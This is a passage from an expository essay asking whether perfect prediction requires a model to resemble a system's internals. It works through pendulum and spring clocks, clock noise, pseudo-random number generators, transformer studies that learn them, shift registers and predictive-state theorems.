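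McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects instead that the table may not be as mindless as it looks. An automatic procedure could produce it from a working model of a mind, by a series of transformations that make the program faster and much larger. McDermott argues that we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the model. That may be right, but it doesn't make the table resemble one mechanism more than another. If we filled one table from the machine that reasons in English and another from the machine that translates first, the two would be identical.

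The records are identical as long as the table contains only words. McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and that a judge could detect a machine whose delays didn't reflect this. His version of the table therefore stores a time for every character. The two reasoning machines might well differ in their delays, because translation takes time. If the observer times the replies, some of the steps inside affect the record.

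### Heat and a sea voyage

A defender of the claim can make the same reply about clocks. Two clocks appear to agree if they stay on a mantelpiece and nobody reads them more finely than the minute. They may stop agreeing if the room gets warmer or someone puts them on a ship.

The time that a pendulum takes for a complete swing, there and back, is

$$T=2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}$$

where $L$ is its length and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. This holds for small swings. Because of the square root, a small percentage change in length or gravity produces half that percentage change in the time:

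$$\frac{\Delta T}{T}\approx\frac12\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}-\frac12\,\frac{\Delta g}{g}$$

A steel rod lengthens by about 11.5 millionths for each degree Celsius. Each swing then takes 5.75 millionths longer, so over the 86,400 seconds in a day the clock loses 86,400 × 0.00000575 ≈ 0.5 seconds per degree. In a room that is 10 degrees warmer, it loses 5 seconds a day and is a minute behind after 12 days.

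Gravity can have a much larger effect. In 1672 the French astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock to Cayenne, about 5 degrees north of the equator, and found that it ran slow. Newton's *Principia* gives the loss as 2 minutes 28 seconds a day, or about 6 seconds an hour. According to the Académie des sciences, Christiaan Huygens's precision clock was off by less than 1 second an hour, so the loss looks too large to be ordinary error. Carelessness was another possible explanation. When clocks failed on an earlier voyage, Huygens had blamed Richer for not oiling them and not restarting one that had stopped.

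We can check Richer's result against modern values of gravity. The standard formula for sea level gives 9.8097 metres per second squared at the latitude of Paris and 9.7807 at that of Cayenne. The expected loss is

$$86{,}400\times\frac12\times\frac{9.8097-9.7807}{9.8097}\approx128\ \text{seconds a day}$$

or 2 minutes 8 seconds. That leaves 20 seconds of Newton's figure to explain. Cayenne is perhaps 15 degrees warmer than Paris on average, which would account for 7 or 8 of them, and the rest is presumably error. Richer also made a second measurement that agrees better. He marked on an iron rod the length of a pendulum that beat seconds at Cayenne, and back in Paris it turned out to be 1¼ lines shorter than the local one, which was 440.6 lines long (a line was about 2¼ millimetres). Gravity predicts a difference of 1.3 lines.

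Huygens and Newton knew what was inside the clock, and inferred from the slower pendulum that the spinning Earth is flattened at the poles. Someone who knew how gravity varies over the Earth but had never seen inside the clock could instead infer that something in the case depended on gravity.

A watch with a balance spring would not have slowed in this way. Its timekeeper is a small wheel that a spiral spring turns back and forth, and the time for one oscillation is

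$$T=2\pi\sqrt{\frac{I}{\kappa}}$$

where $I$ measures how hard it is to turn the wheel and $\kappa$ is the stiffness of the spring. Gravity does not appear in the formula. A balanced wheel turns about its own centre, so its weight neither helps nor hinders the motion.

Richer could not have tried this, since Huygens only introduced his balance-spring watch in 1675. It would also have been a confusing test. Heat makes a steel spring less stiff, and a simple watch with a steel spring and a brass balance loses something like 10 seconds a day per degree. At 15 degrees warmer it would lose about two and a half minutes, almost exactly what Newton reported for the pendulum. To tell the two kinds of works apart, one has to change the temperature and the gravity separately. These are approximate results for three kinds of clock that start at 25 °C:

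| Timekeeper | 10 degrees warmer | 10 degrees cooler | Gravity of Cayenne instead of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel pendulum | loses 5 s a day | gains 5 s a day | loses 128 s a day |
| Brass balance, steel spring | loses 100 s a day | gains 100 s a day | no change |
| Quartz tuning fork | loses 0.3 s a day | loses 0.3 s a day | no noticeable change |

The quartz row has an odd pattern because manufacturers cut these crystals to vibrate fastest near 25 °C, so a slightly higher or lower temperature barely changes their rate. Clockmakers can also remove some of the other differences. A pendulum rod made of invar, a nickel-iron alloy, expands only about a tenth as much as a steel one, but the clock would still lose two minutes a day at Cayenne.

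This partly helps the defender. The 720-entry table now fails, and a predictor that works in every room and at every latitude has to treat the pendulum clock and the spring watch differently. It must contain at least one fact about their works, which is that the pendulum clock's rate depends on gravity and the watch's does not. Theorems about interventions extend the point to other systems. But the predictor can store this fact as a couple of coefficients. Given a thermometer reading, the local value of $g$ and the formula above, it will predict Richer's clock quite well without containing a pendulum or anything that moves like one.

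### Noise in the microseconds

With fine enough readings, the clock doesn't have to go anywhere. All clocks run slightly fast at some moments and slightly slow at others, and the pattern of these errors depends on what keeps the time. The usual measure is the *Allan deviation*, which the physicist David Allan introduced in the 1960s. One compares the clock with a steadier one over many equal intervals of length $\tau$, and works out the average fractional rate error $\bar y_k$ in each interval. Then

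$$\sigma_y(\tau)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\left\langle(\bar y_{k+1}-\bar y_k)^2\right\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over all pairs of neighbouring intervals. If a clock gains 3 microseconds in one second and 1 microsecond in the next, its rate has changed by 2 millionths, and that pair alone would give √(½ × 2²) ≈ 1.4 millionths. A clock that always gains exactly 3 microseconds a second has an Allan deviation of zero. It is wrong, but perfectly steady.

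The calculation is then repeated for longer and longer intervals. Typical figures for three types of precision clock are roughly as follows:

| Clock | Over 1 second | Over 1 day | As the interval grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz in a temperature-controlled oven | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-10}$ | level at first, then rises |
| Caesium beam | $5\times10^{-12}$ | $3\times10^{-14}$ | falls as $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ for days |
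| Hydrogen maser | $10^{-13}$ | $10^{-15}$ | falls for hours, then levels off or rises |

The shapes come from the physics inside each clock. A quartz crystal ages, so its rate drifts, and longer averaging eventually makes the comparison worse. A caesium clock tunes a microwave signal to a natural frequency of caesium atoms. The random errors in detecting a limited number of atoms cancel out over time, which gives the steady fall. In a hydrogen maser, the atoms themselves emit the microwaves inside a metal cavity. The signal is very steady over short periods, but small changes in the cavity slowly shift it. Over a day, these instabilities amount to about 9 microseconds for the quartz clock, 3 billionths of a second for the caesium clock and a tenth of a billionth for the maser, so someone reading a dial to the minute would not notice them for years.

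Even this evidence can mislead. Many laboratories use a quartz oscillator that a radio receiver corrects with time signals from atomic clocks on satellites. Its noise looks like that of quartz over a second and like that of an atomic clock over several days, although the box contains no atomic clock. The noise correctly indicates what regulates the output over each length of time, but not which parts are in the box.

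Forecasting from this evidence also requires only a very simple model. Most of the noise can't be predicted from outside, but a few numbers that describe the curve are enough to give reasonable odds for each possible error. A forecaster can estimate those numbers from past readings without knowing anything about caesium.

### What stays hidden

Some differences survive both the voyage and the microsecond readings. The hour hand of a clock has to turn twelve times more slowly than the minute hand, and clockmakers usually manage this in two stages. In one clock, a gear with 10 teeth drives one with 30, and a gear with 8 teeth drives one with 32:

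$$\frac{30}{10}\times\frac{32}{8}=12$$

Another clock uses 12 teeth to drive 36 and 10 to drive 40, which again gives a ratio of 12. If the teeth are perfect, the hands of the two clocks agree at every instant, in any weather and at any latitude, so watching the hands can't show which gears are inside. It can't show the mass of the pendulum bob either, because the mass does not appear in the formula for the swing.

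Real gear teeth aren't perfect. The 10-tooth gear turns once an hour, so a new tooth engages every 6 minutes, while the 12-tooth gear engages one every 5. A good enough camera might pick up a tiny unevenness in the hour hand that repeats at one of those intervals. A heavy bob and a light one of the same size will also respond slightly differently to changes in air pressure. The defender can give many more examples like these, and it would be rash to claim that no instrument could ever detect a particular working part from its effects on the hands.

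Other features of a clock, such as a spare wheel that touches nothing or the clockmaker's initials inside the case, make no difference to the hands, however precisely anyone reads them. An observer could find the wheel, and perhaps the initials, by weighing or X-raying the clock, but the weight and the X-ray picture would then be part of the behaviour to predict. As we add more of these measurements, the claim that accurate prediction requires resembling the inside comes closer to being true, but it also tells us less. A model that predicts X-ray pictures has to represent the works simply because the pictures show them.

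## Pseudo-random number generators

Pseudo-random number generators are a cleaner test than clocks, because heat, gravity and noise reveal something about a clock's mechanism. A generator is a procedure, usually a short computer program, that produces random-looking numbers by fixed rules. Its outputs are exact, and they are the same whether the rules are followed on a laptop or on paper, so someone who records only the numbers learns nothing about what is doing the arithmetic.

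### Seed, state and output

A generator's *state* is everything it carries over from one step to the next. At each step it updates the state by a fixed rule and computes an output from it. The *seed* is the number that sets the first state, and restarting a generator from the same seed produces the same outputs. *Predictability*, a page on the website of the PCG family of generators, compares a generator to an enormous book of numbers. The seed determines which page we start from, and the state is our place in the book. Nobody has to store the book, because the program can compute each entry when we reach it.

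One of the simplest types is the *linear congruential generator*, which uses the rule

$$x_{t+1}=(a\,x_t+c)\bmod m$$

where "mod $m$" means the remainder after division by $m$. The state and the output are the same number. With $a=5$, $c=3$ and $m=16$, starting from 0, the generator produces

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then returns to 0. The number after 13 is 4, for example, because 5 × 13 + 3 = 68, which is four sixteens and 4 left over.

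An observer who knows $m$ can work out the other two constants from the first three outputs. The first step gives $a\times0+c=3$, so $c$ is 3. The second step requires $3a+3$ to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 16, and 5 is the only multiplier below 16 that fits. Real generators can be even easier to work out. PCG gives the example of the default generator in the GNU C++ library, whose first two outputs are 16,807 and 282,475,249. The second is the square of the first, which suggests a multiplier of 16,807 and an increment of zero, and the third output confirms this.

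So far this favours the claim that prediction leads to the internals. But a predictor doesn't need the multiplier. Here is the same sequence in rows of four:

| Positions | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| 5 to 8 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 to 12 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| 13 to 16 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 9 |

Every column goes up by 4 at each row, with 13 + 4 = 17 wrapping round to 1. Adding 4 (mod 16) to the number four places back therefore predicts every number from the fifth onwards, without multiplying by 5.

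The rule works because of what happens when the generator's own rule runs several times. After $r$ steps,

$$x_{t+r}=\left(a^r x_t+c\,(1+a+\dots+a^{r-1})\right)\bmod m$$

For $r=4$ the multiplier is 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 1 when we take out sixteens, so the multiplication disappears. The added constant is 3 × (1 + 5 + 25 + 125) = 468, which leaves 4. Other distances give other rules:

| Places back | Multiply by | Then add |
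|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 |

Rules that use older numbers need more memory and less arithmetic, and the last rule only copies an earlier number. Once they have enough numbers to start from, all five rules predict the undisturbed sequence perfectly. All five also have a state match with the generator, but only the first has a step match. The states match because the numbers in each rule's memory pass through sixteen combinations as the generator passes through its sixteen states.

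The difference becomes visible if someone interferes. Suppose that the fifth number should be 4, and somebody changes the state to 5 at that moment:

| Position | Generator | Recurrence predicts | Four-back rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (changed from 4) | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 7 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| 8 | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Neither method could have predicted the change. Afterwards the recurrence makes no mistakes, because it uses only the latest number. The four-back rule gets the next three numbers wrong, because it is still using numbers from before the change, and then it is perfect again.

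In a misprint, the state stays at 4 and only the printed number is wrong, so the generator goes on to 7, 6, 1 and 8. The recurrence predicts 12 instead of 7, then is right again from the next number on. The four-back rule gets the next three numbers right, then predicts 9 instead of 8. In both cases, someone who can't look inside a predictor can tell from the timing of its mistakes how far back in the sequence it looks.

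### A network trained on the numbers

A person found the four-back rule by looking at a table. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) found that neural networks learn a similar rule from examples alone. They trained transformers, the type behind current language models. A transformer turns each item in a sequence into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Its *attention heads* then combine information from earlier positions, weighting some more than others, and the network uses the result to predict the next item.

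In the simpler of two experiments, the modulus was always 2,048 (2¹¹). The training data consisted of 100,000 sequences with many different multipliers and increments. Tao and colleagues tested the network only on multipliers and increments that were absent from the training data and that make the generator produce all 2,048 numbers before repeating. The network therefore had to adapt to each new generator from the numbers it was given. Each number was entered as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 is even or that it comes after 5.

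A transformer with a single layer and a single attention head could predict the sequence. Its accuracy rose in steps as the sequence went on, with jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and later powers of two. If it had solved for the constants by algebra, it would have been right from the fourth number onwards.

The reason is that when the modulus is a power of two, the last $k$ binary digits of a full-length sequence repeat every $2^k$ steps. The last digit alternates, and the last two repeat every 4 steps (in the mod-16 example, they cycle through 0, 3, 2, 1). A predictor that looks back $2^k$ places can therefore copy the last $k$ digits without any calculation. The higher digits also become easier to predict, because their patterns are shorter in the sequence of every $2^k$-th number. Each time the record doubles in length, the predictor can look back twice as far and copy one more digit.

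Several pieces of evidence show that the network really does this:

- The direction in which the embeddings vary most separates even numbers from odd ones. The next two directions sort numbers by their remainder after division by 4, and later ones do the same for higher powers of two. The network had constructed binary digits out of arbitrary symbols.
- At each position, the attention head gives most weight to the number $2^k$ places back, where $2^k$ is the largest power of two that fits in the record, and the next most to the number half as far back. At position 100 these are 64 and 32 places back.
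- When Tao and colleagues blocked everything except the position with the most weight, the network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones. Restoring the second position improved the copying and did little for the high digits, so the network must calculate those from the many positions with small weights.
- In the later part of the network, each unit responds to a regularly spaced set of possible answers. The sets overlap at the correct one, and adding up more units picks it out more sharply.

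This is a long way from $ax+c$. The generator uses one number and does the same multiplication and addition at every step. The network reaches back over more than half of the record, treats the digits separately, and improves as the record grows. Part of the difference comes from the task, since the generator has its constants built in and the network has to cope with constants it hasn't met. That doesn't explain all of it, because three numbers would have been enough to find them. Nor is the recurrence itself too much for such a small network. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, prove that one can construct a transformer with one layer and one head that runs it for given constants. (Whether one this small could also solve for the constants is another matter.)

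The two procedures have something in common. The last $k$ binary digits of a linear congruential generator with a power-of-two modulus form a smaller generator with the same multiplier and increment and a modulus of $2^k$. If we count only those digits as output, merging all states that share them gives a homomorphism from the large generator to the small one. The network uses a series of these smaller generators, which are part of the system's state structure. We can't infer the hardware from them, however, because a mechanical calculator working in decimal would produce the same sequence, and a predictor of its output could use the same binary digits.

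In the second experiment the modulus varied as well, and the tests used moduli that were absent from the training data. This was much harder, and networks with fewer than three layers did badly. In a four-layer network, Tao and colleagues found one attention head that gave nearly all its weight to the largest numbers so far in the sequence. That is a sensible way to estimate the modulus, which is larger than every output. To check whether the head was estimating the modulus, they replaced its output with what it produces for a generator with modulus 1,024. The network, which was predicting a generator with modulus 2,048, then often predicted numbers below 1,024.

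Other heads grouped numbers by their remainders after division by small primes. For a modulus of 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², removing the head that dealt with 7 destroyed the network's ability to predict the parts of the number that depend on 7 and did less harm to the rest. The network has these heads because an observer has to work out properties of the modulus. The generator has no counterpart to any of them, because its modulus is a fixed constant that it never estimates or breaks into primes.

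What the network learned also depended on how difficult its training examples were. When the moduli varied, networks first learned to predict sequences that repeated within the record, where copying is enough, and only later those with longer cycles. A network learned to predict new generators when trained only on long cycles, but not when trained only on short ones. This fits the elimination argument's premise that harder tests rule out cruder solutions, although the solution the network learned still differed from the generator's.

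The method also works for much larger moduli. When trained and tested on the same modulus, a two-layer network reached 100% accuracy on new generators, for moduli up to 2³², about 4.3 billion. The number of earlier outputs it needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many. For moduli not used in training, Tao and colleagues got as far as 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

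### When the state is hidden

All these generators output their whole state. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, October 2025), by two members of the same group, studies *permuted congruential generators*, which hide most of it. NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing, uses one by default. The state still follows the linear congruential rule, but the generator scrambles the binary digits and outputs only some of them. One common version combines the upper and lower halves of the state, keeps half the digits, and rotates them by an amount that depends on the state's top few digits. If the state has 16 binary digits and the output has 8, an average of 256 states produce each output, so the latest number no longer determines the next one.

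A single network trained on several kinds of generator predicted all of them with over 90% accuracy after seeing 512 numbers of a new sequence. Networks that specialised in one kind were nearly perfect after 128. For one permuted type, Tao and Barkeshli measured how much of the sequence a network needed for 90% accuracy, and it came to about

$$\tfrac12\sqrt m$$

numbers, or 128 for a modulus of 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for 2²², the largest they tried. From 2²⁰ upwards the networks made almost no progress within the training budget unless they had first learned a smaller modulus or had examples of one mixed in.

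The most surprising result involves a simpler generator that outputs only the top binary digits of its state, without scrambling it. Even when the generator output a single digit at a time, the network predicted the 256th digit correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a modulus of 2¹⁶, 2⁴⁵ combinations of multiplier, increment and seed give a full cycle, so 45 digits could in principle be enough to identify one. But the network has to extract that information without being given the rule that generated the digits.

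The networks seem to have picked up some of the generators' structure. The one trained on several kinds of generator had no labels for them, but by the 128th number, the activity in its third layer clearly differed between kinds. This fits the task, because the same past numbers can lead to different next numbers depending on the kind of generator. In a network trained on a generator with rotation, the embeddings grouped numbers by how many zeros they have and how those zeros cluster, features that stay the same when the digits rotate. Accuracy again rose in steps at powers of two. But Tao and Barkeshli leave a full account of the networks' procedure to future work, so we can't yet say how closely its steps match the generators'.

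Knowing a generator's internals can greatly reduce the number of outputs needed to predict it. NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state, so if the square-root trend continued, a network would need about 2⁶³ outputs, or nine billion billion. Tao and Barkeshli contrast their approach with a 2020 attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues, which recovers the state of this type of generator from 64 outputs. The attack can take 20,000 hours of processor time, and it requires knowing the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling steps in advance. A defender of the claim could reasonably say that knowing the internals matters most when data are scarce, even if a predictor without that knowledge would eventually catch up.

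### Two registers with one output

Engineers regularly build generators with the same output but different wiring, so a skeptic of the claim doesn't have to rely on networks. A *linear-feedback shift register* is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step the digits move one cell to the right, and feedback wiring fills the empty cell on the left. The output is the digit in the rightmost cell. The wiring adds digits mod 2, so 1 + 1 = 0.

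Dubrova (2008), in *An Equivalence Preserving Transformation from the Fibonacci to the Galois NLFSRs*, gives a pair with three cells each. In the *Fibonacci* version, the new left-hand digit is the sum of the middle and right-hand digits. In the *Galois* version, the right-hand digit goes straight back to the left-hand cell, and the circuit also adds it to the digit that is moving from the left-hand cell to the middle. If the first register starts at 001 and the second at 101, they go through these states:

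| Step | Output of both | Fibonacci cells | Galois cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 001 | 101 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 010 | 010 |
| 4 | 1 | 101 | 001 |
| 5 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 6 | 1 | 111 | 011 |
| 7 | 1 | 011 | 111 |

Both registers then return to their starting states, so their outputs agree forever. Each of the seven states in one register pairs with exactly one state in the other, and this pairing is an isomorphism. But the adder sits in a different place in each register, and the left-hand cells differ whenever the output is 1. At step 2, both registers contain 100. If the right-hand digit were flipped in both, the Fibonacci register would go on to output 1, 0, 1, 1 and the Galois register 1, 0, 0, 1.

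Designers choose between the two for practical reasons. A large Galois register can run faster than a Fibonacci register because it uses several small circuits in parallel instead of one large feedback circuit. Dubrova shows that registers with more complicated, non-linear feedback also have equivalents of this kind, usually more than one.

There is also a standard way to work backwards from the output of a linear register. Massey (1969), in *Shift-Register Synthesis and BCH Decoding*, showed that a procedure devised by Elwyn Berlekamp finds a shortest linear register that produces any given sequence. The procedure, now called the *Berlekamp–Massey algorithm*, takes the digits one at a time and changes its current register only when that register predicts the next digit wrongly. It then combines the register's feedback with that of an earlier register that also failed, and adds cells if needed.

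The result is unique once the record is at least twice as long as the register. For example, the five digits 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 fit two registers with three cells, one of which predicts 0 next and the other 1, so the sixth digit shows which register is correct. Massey points out that the method is efficient, since a register with 100 cells can run for 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps before it repeats, and the algorithm needs only 200 digits to predict all of them.

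The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm finds a shortest shift register that reproduces a generator's output, but not always the register that produced it. Its result is in Massey's standard form, which has Fibonacci wiring. If the generator uses a Galois register, the algorithm gives the right number of cells and an equivalent feedback rule but the wrong wiring. If the generator's register is longer than necessary, the number of cells is wrong too.

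The lamp from the first section shows how this happens. Its pattern, in digits, is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. After four digits, the algorithm produces a two-cell register that adds the last two digits modulo 2 to get the next. The tape loop is a three-cell register with no adder, which circulates the same three digits. The algorithm would not switch to the three-cell register even after another million digits, because the two-cell register predicts every digit correctly.

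### Looking random and being predictable

As with the lamp, a model can match a generator's statistics without predicting its output. The mod-16 generator produces each number from 0 to 15 exactly once per cycle. A fair sixteen-sided die matches those frequencies in the long run, but as a predictor it loses 4 bits on every number, while the four-back rule loses none. The sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 15 also has the same frequencies, though it is obviously not random, and a rule for that sequence predicts it without losing any bits.

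PCG illustrates the same point with a short list of numbers from a computer's random source, printed on a web page. The numbers would look random to a new reader, but anyone who comes back the next day can predict all of them because the page hasn't changed.

A network can also produce output that looks much like a generator's while being mediocre at predicting it. Li and Zeng trained a transformer on output from the Mersenne Twister, another popular generator, and saved copies when it was getting between 63% and 89% of the training numbers right. The sequences it then produced passed 11 of the 15 tests for randomness in a standard suite from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

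People often judge a model by whether its output looks right. For a random-looking system, this is a very weak test of whether the model resembles the inside of the system, because every good generator and every fair coin passes it.

### Generators that nobody can predict

Some generators are meant to withstand prediction by anyone who lacks the seed. Cryptographers call them *cryptographically secure*, and use a precise standard, the *next-bit test*. Suppose an algorithm $M$ sees the first $i$ binary digits of the output and guesses the next. A generator passes if, for every position $i$ and every algorithm that runs within a set time limit,

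$$\left|\Pr\left[M(x_1,\ldots,x_i)=x_{i+1}\right]-\tfrac12\right|<\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number and the probability is over random seeds. The algorithm may know exactly how the generator works, as long as it doesn't know the seed. Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators*, a set of course notes, gives Andrew Yao's theorem of 1982 that this one test covers all the others. If any fast procedure could tell the output from coin tosses, one could turn it into a fast procedure that predicts some digit better than chance.

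A pseudo-random number generator can be very simple inside. The state of one described in lecture notes from the University of Washington is a single number $x$. At each step, the generator replaces $x$ with the remainder of $x^2$ after division by a fixed number $N$, the product of two suitable primes, and outputs the last binary digit of the new $x$. With $N=7\times11=77$ and a seed of 4, the states are 16, 25, 9 and 4, and the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Because $N$ is so small, the sequence repeats after four steps. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to predict the output without the seed. According to the notes, the output is pseudorandom if numbers like $N$ are hard to factor.

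Nobody has proved that any pseudo-random number generator passes the next-bit test. Such a proof would establish the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and would also settle whether P equals NP.

Experts have been wrong about particular generators before. According to PCG, Donald Knuth argued in 1980 that a linear congruential generator would be hard to crack if it had secret constants and dropped its low digits, while others were already developing efficient ways to crack it. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This shows that assumptions about what is hard to crack can fail, but they gave no details that would show whether any generator is affected.

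If the assumption holds for a given generator, its accuracy figures look very strange from the point of view of the original claim. Consider a well-designed generator with a seed of 256 binary digits, and a forecaster who has recorded plenty of output and can try a trillion seeds a second:

| What the forecaster also knows | Chance of getting the next digit right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About ½ |
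| The algorithm | About ½ |
| The algorithm and half of the seed | About ½ |
| The algorithm and all but 40 digits of the seed | 1, after about a second of searching |
| The algorithm and the whole seed | 1 |

In the third row there are still 2¹²⁸ seeds to try, which would take about ten billion billion years. Accuracy therefore stays flat as the forecaster learns more about the internals, then jumps to certainty once few enough seeds remain to search. A copy that is exact except for one digit of its seed will normally agree with the original about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

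For everyone else, the best model is a fair coin. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove a version of this by applying the minimum description length principle only to models that run in a feasible amount of time. They give separate names to the two parts of the total. The length of the best model is the *epiplexity* $S$, which measures how much structure a limited observer can learn. The loss that remains is the *time-bounded entropy* $H$. For $n$ digits from a secure generator with a random seed,

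$$n-2-n\varepsilon<H\le n+k,\qquad S\le k+n\varepsilon$$

where $k$ is a fixed constant and $\varepsilon$ is again tiny. The observer loses essentially 1 bit per digit, exactly as with coin tosses, and the model that achieves this contains almost nothing.

A coin resembles nothing inside the generator. It is also the best feasible model of other generators that work in completely different ways. JAX, a machine learning library, makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A secure generator built on that plan would contain a counter that goes up by one at each step, while the generator above repeatedly squares a number.

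These results also show that the formula for how much an internal fact is worth applies only to forecasters who make the best possible use of the past. A 256-digit seed can save such forecasters at most 256 bits over a whole record. But a real forecaster who receives the seed of a secure generator saves nearly a million bits on a million digits, because no real forecaster can work out the seed from the output, even though the first few hundred digits determine it. So even when past behaviour contains all the information about a system's internals, a real forecaster may still predict much better if told them directly.

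This supports the claim in one respect, because knowing the seed improves prediction far more than information theory alone suggests. But it also counts against the claim, because a forecaster can have the best model anyone could find and know nothing about the inside of the generator. If somebody discovers an attack, the coin will no longer be that person's best model, even though the generator hasn't changed.

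### What a perfect predictor must contain

Defenders of the claim can still reasonably reply that a coin is not an accurate predictor, even though no one can do better. The claim was about what happens as forecasts become more accurate, and every perfect predictor in this section has the generator's state.

If two states of a generator lead to different outputs at some point in the future, a predictor that is always right must eventually make different forecasts for them, so something in the predictor must differ between the two cases. The sixteen states of the mod-16 generator all lead to different future outputs, so a perfect predictor of it needs at least sixteen states of its own, which takes 4 bits of memory. The four-back rule easily meets this requirement, since anyone who knows the last four numbers knows the generator's state. A predictor of the three-cell registers must keep track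 of which of the seven steps they have reached. A predictor that never fails on a secure generator must contain information that identifies the seed, or at least narrows it down to seeds that produce the same future outputs.

This seems right, and it is more than many skeptics would grant. But it shows only that the predictor's state must correspond to the generator's. The predictor can store that state as a number, as the last few outputs or as a position in a list, and the argument doesn't require it to multiply by 5 or to have an adder where the generator has one.

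The "information equivalent to the state" has to be in a form that the predictor can use. A thousand digits from a secure generator with a 256-digit seed will almost certainly fit only one seed, so they contain the equivalent information, but having them written down isn't enough to predict the next digit. The usable form doesn't have to be the seed and the algorithm. A list of the next million digits would also predict them perfectly, although somebody would have to run the generator to write it.

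## What prediction does fix

On the intermediate view, perfect prediction determines which pasts a predictor must tell apart, but not what machinery it uses. This view applies to much more than pseudo-random number generators. Mathematicians have proved versions of it for automata, random processes and the linear systems that engineers use. It needs a correction, though, because the distinctions a perfect predictor must make sometimes correspond to no states inside the system it predicts.

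### Which pasts to tell apart

Two pasts are equivalent when they give the same distribution over futures. In symbols, the histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent when

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_k\mid h)=P(x_1,\ldots,x_k\mid h')$$

for every length $k$ and every sequence of future outputs $x_1,\ldots,x_k$. (If the system takes inputs, the two sides must agree for each sequence of future inputs as well.) A *predictive state* is a class of pasts that are all equivalent to each other. Once we have seen two beats, the lamp that repeats on, on, off has three predictive states, one for each position in the pattern. It makes no difference whether the lamp has been running for a minute or a year.

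The definition refers to the whole future because two pasts can give the same odds for the next output but different odds for the sequence of outputs that follows. Suppose a box tosses a coin twice, showing each result as 0 or 1. It then shows 0 if the tosses agreed and 1 if they differed, and starts again. After the first toss, the next digit has even odds whichever way the coin fell. A predictor that threw away the first result would do no worse on the second digit, but it would have to guess the third, and its average loss would be 1 bit per digit instead of ⅔.

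Treating two pasts alike when they lead to different futures always makes predictions less accurate, provided that both pasts actually occur. Suppose two pasts are equally common, and the chance of light on the next beat is 25% after one and 75% after the other. A predictor that distinguishes them can get its average loss down to 0.81 bits. A predictor that treats them alike can do no better than forecast 50% after both, which gives a loss of one bit. A perfect predictor must therefore differ internally in some way between any two predictive states.

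A complete transcript of the past would meet this requirement, since it distinguishes every possible past. The requirement is more informative for the smallest perfect predictor.

### The smallest perfect predictor

For machines without randomness, the main result is the *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. For example, a lamp might be lit whenever the number of button presses so far is a multiple of three. Pasts with 4 and 7 presses are equivalent, because in both cases the lamp next lights after two more presses. Pasts with 4 and 5 presses are not equivalent, because one more press lights the lamp after 5 presses but not after 4. The pasts therefore fall into three classes.

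Any machine that always gets this lamp right has to be in a different state for each class, so it needs at least three states. If it has exactly three, they pair off with the three classes, and the classes determine how each state must lead to the next. The smallest machine is therefore unique, apart from the names of its states. The theorem extends this to any such task: a finite machine can do it only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest one has a state for each class. (Moore had reached a similar result for machines with outputs in 1956.)

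Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved the corresponding result for random processes. They call predictive states *causal states*, and they measure the size of a predictor by the average number of bits needed to record which state it is in. They showed that:

- someone who knows only the current causal state can predict as well as someone who knows the entire past
- no other set of states that predicts equally well needs less memory
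- any set that predicts equally well with the same memory is a relabelling of the causal states, except perhaps for pasts that have zero probability.

For the lamp that repeats on, on, off, storing the current causal state takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A predictor modelled on the six-state counter takes 2.6 bits and predicts no better.

The proofs assume that outputs come in discrete steps, that the process's statistics stay the same over time, and that the observer knows them exactly. Shalizi and Crutchfield expected that some of these restrictions could be dropped. They also proved less than the name "causal" suggests, because they use "cause" in David Hume's weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), causal states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened otherwise only if the observer sees the whole system,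 which is never true of a sealed box.

### Position, speed and other coordinates

Engineers often describe a system by a short list of numbers that change according to linear rules:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of state variables at time $t$, $u_t$ is the input, $y_t$ is the output, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are tables of constants. In the early 1960s, Rudolf Kalman worked out how much of this description the inputs and outputs determine.

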